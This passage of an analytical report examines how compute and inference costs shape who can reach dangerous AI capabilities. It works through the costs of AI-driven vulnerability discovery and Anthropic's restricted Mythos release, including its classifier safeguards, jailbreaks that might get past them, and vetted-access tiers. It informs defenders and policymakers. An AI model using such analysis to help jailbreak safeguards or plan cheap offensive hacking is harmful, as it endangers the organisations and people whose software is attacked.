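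In the *Meek Models* calculation, the leader's error is only 0.09 lower than the small developer's after ten years. But the small developer's error above the floor is seven times the leader's, and that ratio is still growing. The absolute difference matters to someone who needs a reasonably good answer, while someone who needs a system to run for months without a mistake will care about the ratio.

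Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. They assume the frontier horizon doubles every seven months, and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at about 55 percent of the speed. With their constants, ten years after GPT-4's release the frontier model would have a horizon of about 14,000 hours and the fixed-budget model about 67 hours. On a one-hour task, however, the frontier model would succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time and the fixed-budget model about 97 percent.

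The gap on that one-hour task first grows, peaking at about 34 percentage points three and a half years after GPT-4, or roughly the autumn of 2026. Fogelson and colleagues describe these as stylised estimates and not forecasts. Even so, the estimates show how leaders could pull away for years under a theory that predicts eventual convergence.

A harm threshold is a measure with an upper limit, because all that matters is whether an actor has reached it. Pilz and colleagues and the MIT researchers therefore agree that small developers will eventually get a dangerous capability if a fixed level is enough for the harm and shared progress continues, even though they disagree about the gap. Predicting how soon, under either theory, requires good estimates of how fast training is getting more efficient for small developers.

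### What recent evidence shows about returns to compute

In the broadest test, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods.

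Compute accounted for 77 percent of the best model's performance in the first year of the data and 88 percent in the last period, while the compute used for the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent but a score of 90 percent only to 95 percent. Gains therefore shrank as scores approached the maximum, but developers could still get ahead by using more compute.

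Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent, after an adjustment for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. If efficiency had tripled every year, the fall would have been only ninefold. But 15 percent is a low score, and these figures are based on the most efficient model each time. The methods also include distillation from larger models, so some of the small developers' efficiency may depend on a leader's earlier spending.

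Small trainers may benefit less from algorithmic improvements than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small language models to measure how much compute each had saved. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more, and the saving grew with scale. In the experiments it rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that all the gains together reduced the compute needed by about 3,360-fold for a large 2023 training run, but by less than 100-fold for a tiny one.

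This is a problem for both theories, since each assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally. But a criminal group could afford a larger run than the "tiny" ones here. At the price assumed in *Meek Models*, a tiny run of 10^16 operations costs ten cents. The large run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, would cost about $130,000. Somebody with that budget can already use most of the gains that once required a leading laboratory. The risk for small trainers is that the next important improvement will help only at a scale they can't afford.

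*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this bias, in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. It also suggests that the bias might weaken because researchers with a fixed supply of compute may look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The gains from better data spread more evenly. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* used small training runs to compare older and newer model designs, and older and newer public collections of web text. The better data appeared to matter more, although the article warns against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Anyone can download these collections, so small developers get this gain for free.

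The tripling in the invented example is therefore only a convenient round number. Three well-known estimates have the compute needed for a given result halving every six to eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these estimates only appear to agree, since two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models, which fell largely because of distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. An error that large could move the date when a small actor reaches a given capability by many years in either direction.

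Frontier capabilities have not levelled off in the way a simple reading of diminishing returns would suggest. Forecasters have underestimated progress before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported a projection that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass about 80 percent of a set of tests, and a trillion-dollar version 90 percent. The best recorded score was already higher than both, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

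Something similar happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers turned from ever-larger pre-training runs to training models to reason, which for a time gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress was two to three times faster among reasoning models on three measures, but did not accelerate on a fourth.

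Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a commercial version of the argument in October 2026. According to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, he claimed that the company's new Gemini 4 Argon model solved problems for Google's own programmers that earlier models couldn't solve at all. Pichai has an interest in saying so, but he also accepted that developers can build very good products on smaller models, which is close to what the distinction between meek and mighty measures predicts.

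For now the evidence favours Pilz and colleagues on the gap. Leaders still gain new abilities by spending more, and the convergence that *Meek Models* predicts appears mainly on tests with a maximum score. Gundlach and colleagues found a narrowing gap between the best model and the best one in a fixed price range, but the gap looked constant or growing when they used model size as a rough proxy for training compute. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief on their work, *AI* (2026), calls the data suggestive but sparse. None of this is very reassuring about thresholds, because the compute needed for a given result has been falling whether or not the leaders pull away.

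### What the model implies for policy

Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments need one policy for large compute holders and another for those who follow. The large holders will usually discover a dangerous capability first, so governments should require them to test for such capabilities, assess the risks and report what they find. This is practical because there are few of them and their data centres are hard to hide.

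The outcome depends on the "critical period" between the discovery of a capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors. In the invented example, it takes about four years for the capability to reach the $10 million spender and eight to reach the $100,000 one, if nobody publishes or steals the weights. Governments can use this time to build defences, partly with the leaders' own models, and to control the physical materials an attacker would need. Pilz and colleagues think governments may also have to slow the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers. They suggest limiting who can obtain compute, having cloud companies check their customers, and having developers give their weights only to responsible researchers.

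Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar "governance window", but expect rules based on compute to become less effective over time. They cite regulatory thresholds of 10^26 operations in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a result that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 6 × 10^22 in five years, far below either threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would soon be supervising many ordinary research projects. Gundlach and colleagues suggest looking for other things to regulate, such as data, algorithms and research breakthroughs, though this may be even harder because companies can hide ideas more easily than data centres.

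Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to export controls on chips. Restricting a rival's compute can keep it behind indefinitely when more ability always brings an advantage, but only delays the rival when a fixed level of ability is enough. That delay can still be very useful if somebody uses the time to prepare.

*Meek Models* also suggests that a safety-minded developer might need to invest more, so that it sees dangerous capabilities earlier and has longer to study them. The invented example suggests that the benefit depends on how distant the danger is. A leader that triples its spending every year crosses a threshold of 9.5 after six months instead of a year, gaining six months of warning. For a threshold of 12, it gains about three years. As Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, the leader would also hold far more power in the meantime. The extra warning would also be of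 little use if the finished model leaked.

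## How the cost of running a model limits small users

Anyone who obtains a trained model still has to pay to run it, and how much they spend increasingly determines what the model can do. Companies charge for running a model, called inference, by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. A model working on a hard problem may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, run a command, read the output and try something else. If its user stops it early, it fails at tasks it would have finished with more time.

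The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, measured how success on practice hacking tasks changes with the number of tokens a model can use. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. On that curve, spending ten times as much on tokens adds about 18 points.

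Some of the gain comes from letting one attempt run longer, so that the model can try different approaches and correct its mistakes. The user can also start many separate attempts and keep whichever works. If one attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, 14 of them give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and 45 give 90 percent. Running many attempts helps only a user who can tell which one worked. A user can run a program to see whether it crashes, but checking medical advice takes longer. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

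AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Runs of this size can be cheap. AISI's 50-million-token runs on narrower tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

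Paying for more tokens doesn't help every model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that often ran out of tokens on hacking exercises, yet solved hardly any more of them with a much larger token budget. But McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared models released over about a year and found that newer ones usually scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably.

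The same weights can be below a harm threshold for someone who spends $1 and above it for someone who spends $1,000, so a single score at a modest budget may miss a danger that some users can already afford. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to test at both low and high budgets to show what poorly funded and rich attackers could each do. Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, similarly proposes that developers' safety frameworks take heavy use into account.

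### Why weights might matter less, and to whom

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) considers what would happen if developers stopped making much bigger models and instead got most of their improvement from using more compute at inference, when a model is run. A copy of the weights would then be worth less, because its owner would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay the full cost of running the model.

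Stealing a model's weights avoids the cost of training it but not the cost of running it. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and costs ten cents per question to run. A company with a million questions a day would spend $100,000 a day, so the $100 million it saved by stealing the weights instead of training its own model would cover nearly three years of running costs. If good answers came to need a hundred times as much inference, the company would spend $10 million a day, and the same savings would cover only ten days.

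For the same reason, Ord expects open-weight models to become less useful to honest users and less worrying as a source of dangerous capabilities. Developers could also run fewer copies of a new model at once, and customers with more money would get better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference.

But somebody with five questions pays only $50, even at the higher price. Ord makes an exception for people who can spend everything they have on a few hard tasks, such as a thief who wants a stolen model only for help obtaining a chemical or biological weapon. Extra inference also improves weaker models, so more models will be good enough for these users.

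An earlier version of the argument appears in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which uses the rule of thumb that ten times as much inference compute is worth about five times as much pre-training compute. By that rule, a hundred times as much inference compute would make up for a 25-fold difference in pre-training. But according to the essay, many ways of using extra inference compute stop helping at some point, so a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount.

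In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht expected the shift to prevent some misuse at first, because attackers with little money would have to use one of the few services able to run the best models, and those services are fairly good at blocking abuse. Leicht also expected falling costs to undo this protection soon.

Ord's main argument assumes that training stalls. That hasn't happened so far, so the weights of the best model are still well worth stealing. The exception for small-scale uses holds whether or not training stalls, and it matters more for serious harm. A gang that wanted a model to chat with a million fraud victims would face the running costs Ord describes, but someone looking for one way into one network would not.

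### What $100,000 bought

Anthropic's work on cryptography shows what spending heavily on one problem can achieve. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack on it. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

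The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

One researcher supervised the model, mostly giving the kind of advice a project manager would. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls it particularly concerning that the attack extends well-known tools without inventing fundamentally new mathematics, because AI is especially well suited to that kind of work.

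Few individuals could spend $100,000 on such a project, but a well-funded criminal group or almost any government could. However, that was the cost of a search that succeeded, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would. A group with $100,000 can try only once. Anthropic can afford many failures, because its computing bill for a single quarter, close to $10 billion according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, would pay for about 100,000 projects of this size.

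Checking a result can also take longer than finding it. Another Anthropic researcher had Mythos Preview attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, again for about $100,000. The model took about a week to improve on the best known attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the result was right. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because researchers could run it. Attackers without expert colleagues are therefore better off with tasks where success is obvious, as it is in most break-ins.

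### The cost of finding 266 vulnerabilities

Looking for flaws in ordinary software costs far less than cryptographic research. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 45 agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work for long periods. Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual computer, access to a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular parts of the code and had them work alone.

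The agents working alone found 21 vulnerabilities and the coordinated agents found 266, but coordination was less powerful than these totals suggest. The coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the agents working alone had to search the core directories. Roughly half of the vulnerabilities the coordinated agents found were outside those directories. Inside them, the two methods found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token.

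The coordinated agents also kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate. Doubling the budget for a broad search like this one seems to yield about twice as many flaws, whereas on a single hard task it adds a few percentage points to the chance of success. A group with a tenth of the money might therefore find about a tenth as many flaws in a broad search, which is enough if it needs only one.

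In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, an article for the news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) reported the token counts and added that "few individuals or organizations have the budget" for this kind of research. Converting the tokens into dollars gives a different impression. Anthropic's chart counts output tokens, the ones the models wrote. Its attack on AES used one billion output tokens and cost about $100,000, or $100 per million output tokens, including the cost of the text the model read.

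Published prices suggest a slightly higher rate for Mythos Preview, of $120 to $150 per million output tokens. *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview's price per token at about four to five times that of GPT-5.5, and LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview vs GPT-5.5 Instant* lists a version of GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens.

| Mythos Preview agents | Vulnerabilities | Tokens written | Cost at $100–150 per million | Cost per vulnerability |
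|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 21 | 6.5 million | $650–975 | $31–46 |
| Coordinated | 266 | 27 million | $2,700–4,050 | $10–15 |

These rough estimates leave out staff time, and agents searching through code may read much more for every token they write than agents doing mathematics. But even at ten times the estimate, the larger search would have cost about $27,000 to $40,000, which many small firms and criminal groups could pay. Johnson's claim about budgets therefore looks wrong for this experiment, though the article is right that getting access to frontier models is also an obstacle.

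Token counts are easy to misread because people count different things. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about 20 cents per million tokens, partly because AISI also counts everything the model reads, which is much cheaper than what it writes. A token count is a poor guide to cost without knowing which tokens were counted and which model was used.

The model mattered as well as the budget. When Anthropic coordinated agents running Opus 4.8, one of its cheaper models, they found 41 vulnerabilities.

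### How quickly the price falls

A capability that is expensive at first may become cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord, accepts that new, harder tasks can cost a lot at first. It compares two models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

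Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold every year. Part of the decline comes from cheaper chips, distillation, and models learning to reason in fewer words. This is the access effect applied to inference instead of training. If research like the attack on HAWK followed the same trend, a project that costs $100,000 now would cost $10,000 to $20,000 in a year and $1,000 to $4,000 in two.

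The cost of using AI for original research may fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figures suggest, because such research is very unlike a benchmark with known answers. Epoch AI warns that its figures come from benchmarks, where distilled models do unusually well, and that these models seem more brittle overall. Models below a certain size may also be unable to manage long and varied tasks, however well developers train them. Even if the cost falls only threefold a year, a small actor who can wait still gains a lot, because work that costs $100,000 now would cost about $11,000 after two years.

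### Running a cheap model many times

Some small actors won't have to wait, because a weaker model may already be good enough if they run it often. XBOW, a company that uses AI to test its customers' security, evaluated models in several price categories between January and July 2026 for its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026). The tests measure whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities that XBOW had already found in old versions of real open-source applications.

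XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told Johnson that users can afford to give cheaper models more time, which then "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". Six months earlier this hadn't worked, because an open-weight model would lose track of what it was doing on a long task.

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time, while a frontier model costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time. For $20, a user can run the cheap model 20 times and have an 88 percent chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent. Counting failed attempts, the average cost per success is also lower for the cheap model, at $10 compared with $25 for the frontier model.

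XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* is more measured than Ziegler's remark. Mythos Preview was stronger in XBOW's tests, sometimes by a meaningful margin. XBOW recommends it to users who have more money than time, and says a cheaper model running for longer may suit users in the opposite position. XBOW thought GLM, a Chinese family of open-weight models, resembled a strong closed model from several months earlier. XBOW sells protection against attacks that use AI, so it has an interest in making them sound likely, but its results are consistent with AISI's results on repeated attempts.

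A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task is the better measure, since some models need far fewer tokens than others. The preview version of Meta's lower-cost Muse Spark 1.1 gave poor value for money in XBOW's tests because the service rarely reused text it had already processed.

PentesterLab (2026) describes a model running on a local machine that found a particular vulnerability every time by checking every file in a software project, using 120 million tokens. Frontier models found it only some of the time, and an automated tool missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. The owner of a local model pays mostly for electricity, so reading every file was affordable. The example covers only one vulnerability, and almost every model recognised it on reaching the right file.

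On a broader test, Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, more expensive runs did find more flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 35.58 at a cost of $55.98, while xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 15.58, or 44 percent as much, for $5.60, a tenth of the cost. Ten runs of Grok wouldn't necessarily match one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, though, since they might keep finding the same flaws.

Repeating an attack also fails to help when the model has almost no chance of success. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to leading closed models on short, well-defined tasks but solved none of the scenarios in a test of long attacks with many dependent steps. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 of one simulated attack and then stalled. If a model always gets stuck at the same step,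 a thousand attempts cost a thousand times as much as one and get no further. In a real attack, the failed attempts might also alert the defender.

### Which tasks still depend on money

Cost now does little to stop people from finding a single flaw in a particular program, or from doing any other fairly short task where they can easily recognise success. Many individuals could afford even the roughly $1,000 that researchers spent producing a Firefox exploit. Long attacks depend more on having a good enough model than on money. With such a model, the simulated 20-hour attack would probably cost far less than an expert's time.

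An attacker may need only one unfixed flaw, but defenders usually need to find nearly all the flaws in a large amount of software, which costs much more. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed. Large compute holders can spend money to find flaws first, but this protects people only as fast as maintainers can fix them.

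Extra spending may also help defenders less with other work, such as investigating attacks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared hacking exercises with a test in which agents used security records to investigate a past attack. Success at hacking rose with the budget, but the most expensive investigations were not reliably the best. The extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the crucial clue.

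Actors with large budgets still have an advantage in open-ended research, because most ideas fail and each serious attempt can cost as much as the attack on HAWK. They also have an advantage in urgent work, such as exploiting a new flaw before its owner fixes it, because a cheap model that needs a month is no use if the flaw is fixed the next day. Large compute holders can also act on a scale that nobody else can. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A criminal group renting a hundred chips could run only a tiny fraction of that number, which would seriously limit an attack on thousands of organisations at once but would hardly matter in an attack on a single hospital.

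## Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The search in which coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities would have cost a few thousand dollars, but hardly anyone had access to the model needed to run it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

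Anthropic described three cases in which developers had already fixed the flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

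Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, and set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use them first. The eleven launch partners were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, three security and networking firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) and six large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the whole group. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

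Some of the largest compute holders were therefore also among the first to get access to the best hacking model. This was reasonable, because their software runs on an enormous number of machines, and repairing it also protects people without access to the model.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this kind.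 Even if that means only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were about one in a thousand of them.

### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May update with the same title as the announcement, reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's older model, Opus 4.6.

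The 10,000 is Anthropic's total for its partners, and Anthropic doesn't break down how they checked their findings. It does for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and judged 91 percent to be real, but confirmed only 62 percent as high or critical. If the partners counted the model's own ratings, the same correction would cut 10,000 to about 6,000, which would still be a remarkable number for 50 organisations to find in about a month.

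### Whether the jump in ability was real

The partners were also looking much harder than usual, so a long list of flaws doesn't show that the model was much better than its predecessors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) separates two things an attacker needs to do, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, which is the code or input that uses the flaw to make software do something its owner never intended.

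Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models showed on harder tests. They got similar scores on some other tests, as sceptics had pointed out, but some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and on several older benchmarks both models scored too close to the maximum to show a difference.

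The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, high and critical vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just given away a lot of computation, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked program for transferring data, had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the earlier tools.

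This split between the two skills strengthens the case for withholding the model. Publicly available models were already good at finding flaws, and a defender can usually repair a flaw without writing an exploit, while an attacker needs an exploit to use it. Anthropic was therefore mainly withholding the ability to write exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders outside the project still lost something, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

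### One model, two releases

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for harmful hacking. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it instead. For example, Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Reuters that a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in some code will get a reply from Opus 4.8 (quoted in teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*).

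Both models cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview. A student now paid the same price as a Glasswing partner, but only the partner had permission to use the model for hacking.

A week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. At least part of the explanation for this apparent contradiction is that Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise. The company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak, an unusual prompt that gets past the classifiers, may then reach only the harmless requests in this margin. The margin also meant that the classifiers refused some ordinary questions from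 programmers.

The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June, although Anthropic accepts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that someone will probably find one eventually. Strong safeguards on a public model therefore delay an attacker for an uncertain length of time. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for successful jailbreaks and stop them.

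### OpenAI's restrictions

On 30 April, OpenAI similarly limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It did this "after dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos", according to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI's restriction was narrower because it covered one variant, whereas Anthropic kept its strongest general-purpose model from the public for two months.

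In late June OpenAI also restricted a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6. At the US government's request, it released the model first to a short list of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks.

GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI had put three months ahead of trend, was already widely available, so Mythos Preview would have added less to a criminal's capabilities than you would expect from its scores alone.

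Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that a security company's advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI can help one security firm and hold back its competitor by approving the first firm's application for access sooner.

### How vetted access works

Under its wider scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic loosens the classifiers for customers whose identity and work it has checked. These customers use the model through a service without receiving its weights, so Anthropic keeps the control that Meta gave up when it shared LLaMA's weights with approved researchers.

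The programme covered only less capable models at first, and Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to it on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
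| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid subscription, a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year and employ two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also show public information about its services and evidence of recent work, such as a client reference. Red Team Access also requires background checks, controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. A three-person firm could probably meet these requirements with some effort, but an amateur, however skilled, can't get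 beyond the lowest tier.

The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page says that Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether anyone could compel the applicant to hand over access. A competent security company may therefore be rejected because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

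Checks of this kind confirm a person's identity and job, but they can't predict what an approved tester will do after a bribe or detect that a criminal has taken over the account. The limits on users and the security rules therefore matter as much as the checks themselves. Speed of approval also matters, at least to honest researchers. AppSec Santa describes a case from the programme's first weeks in which the system blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved them that afternoon.

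In August Anthropic began offering some customers results from Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos 5 reads a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask it for an exploit. Anthropic planned to let other security companies build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way.

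This is a promising way to handle a dual-use ability, because a repair is much less dangerous than the skill that produced it. But attackers can also use a list of unrepaired flaws, so the safety of this approach depends heavily on whether customers scan only code they own, as Anthropic intends. The service was also open only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans at first, so it did little for a volunteer or a village clinic.

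### Who benefited from the head start

Toner's "adaptation buffer", the time defenders have before a capability spreads, can be roughly dated for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. By late June, Uren thought restriction was already pointless (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026), and the open-weight GLM-5.3 has since reached similar ability. In August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

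Large companies could fix many flaws in a few months. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Even customers using a weaker public model, Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Anthropic's scanning service. They were repairing their own code with their own paid staff.

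Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a much harder time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical bugs to them, and they had patched 75. Many of those reports were recent, and the usual convention allows 90 days, so a low figure was to be expected. The growth of the backlog since then is more worrying. On 22 May Anthropic listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities of all severities, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, 5,087 had been reported and 629 patched, so the backlog had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

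Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. It surely misses some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them. But it would have to miss about six in every seven for flaws to be repaired as fast as it reports them.

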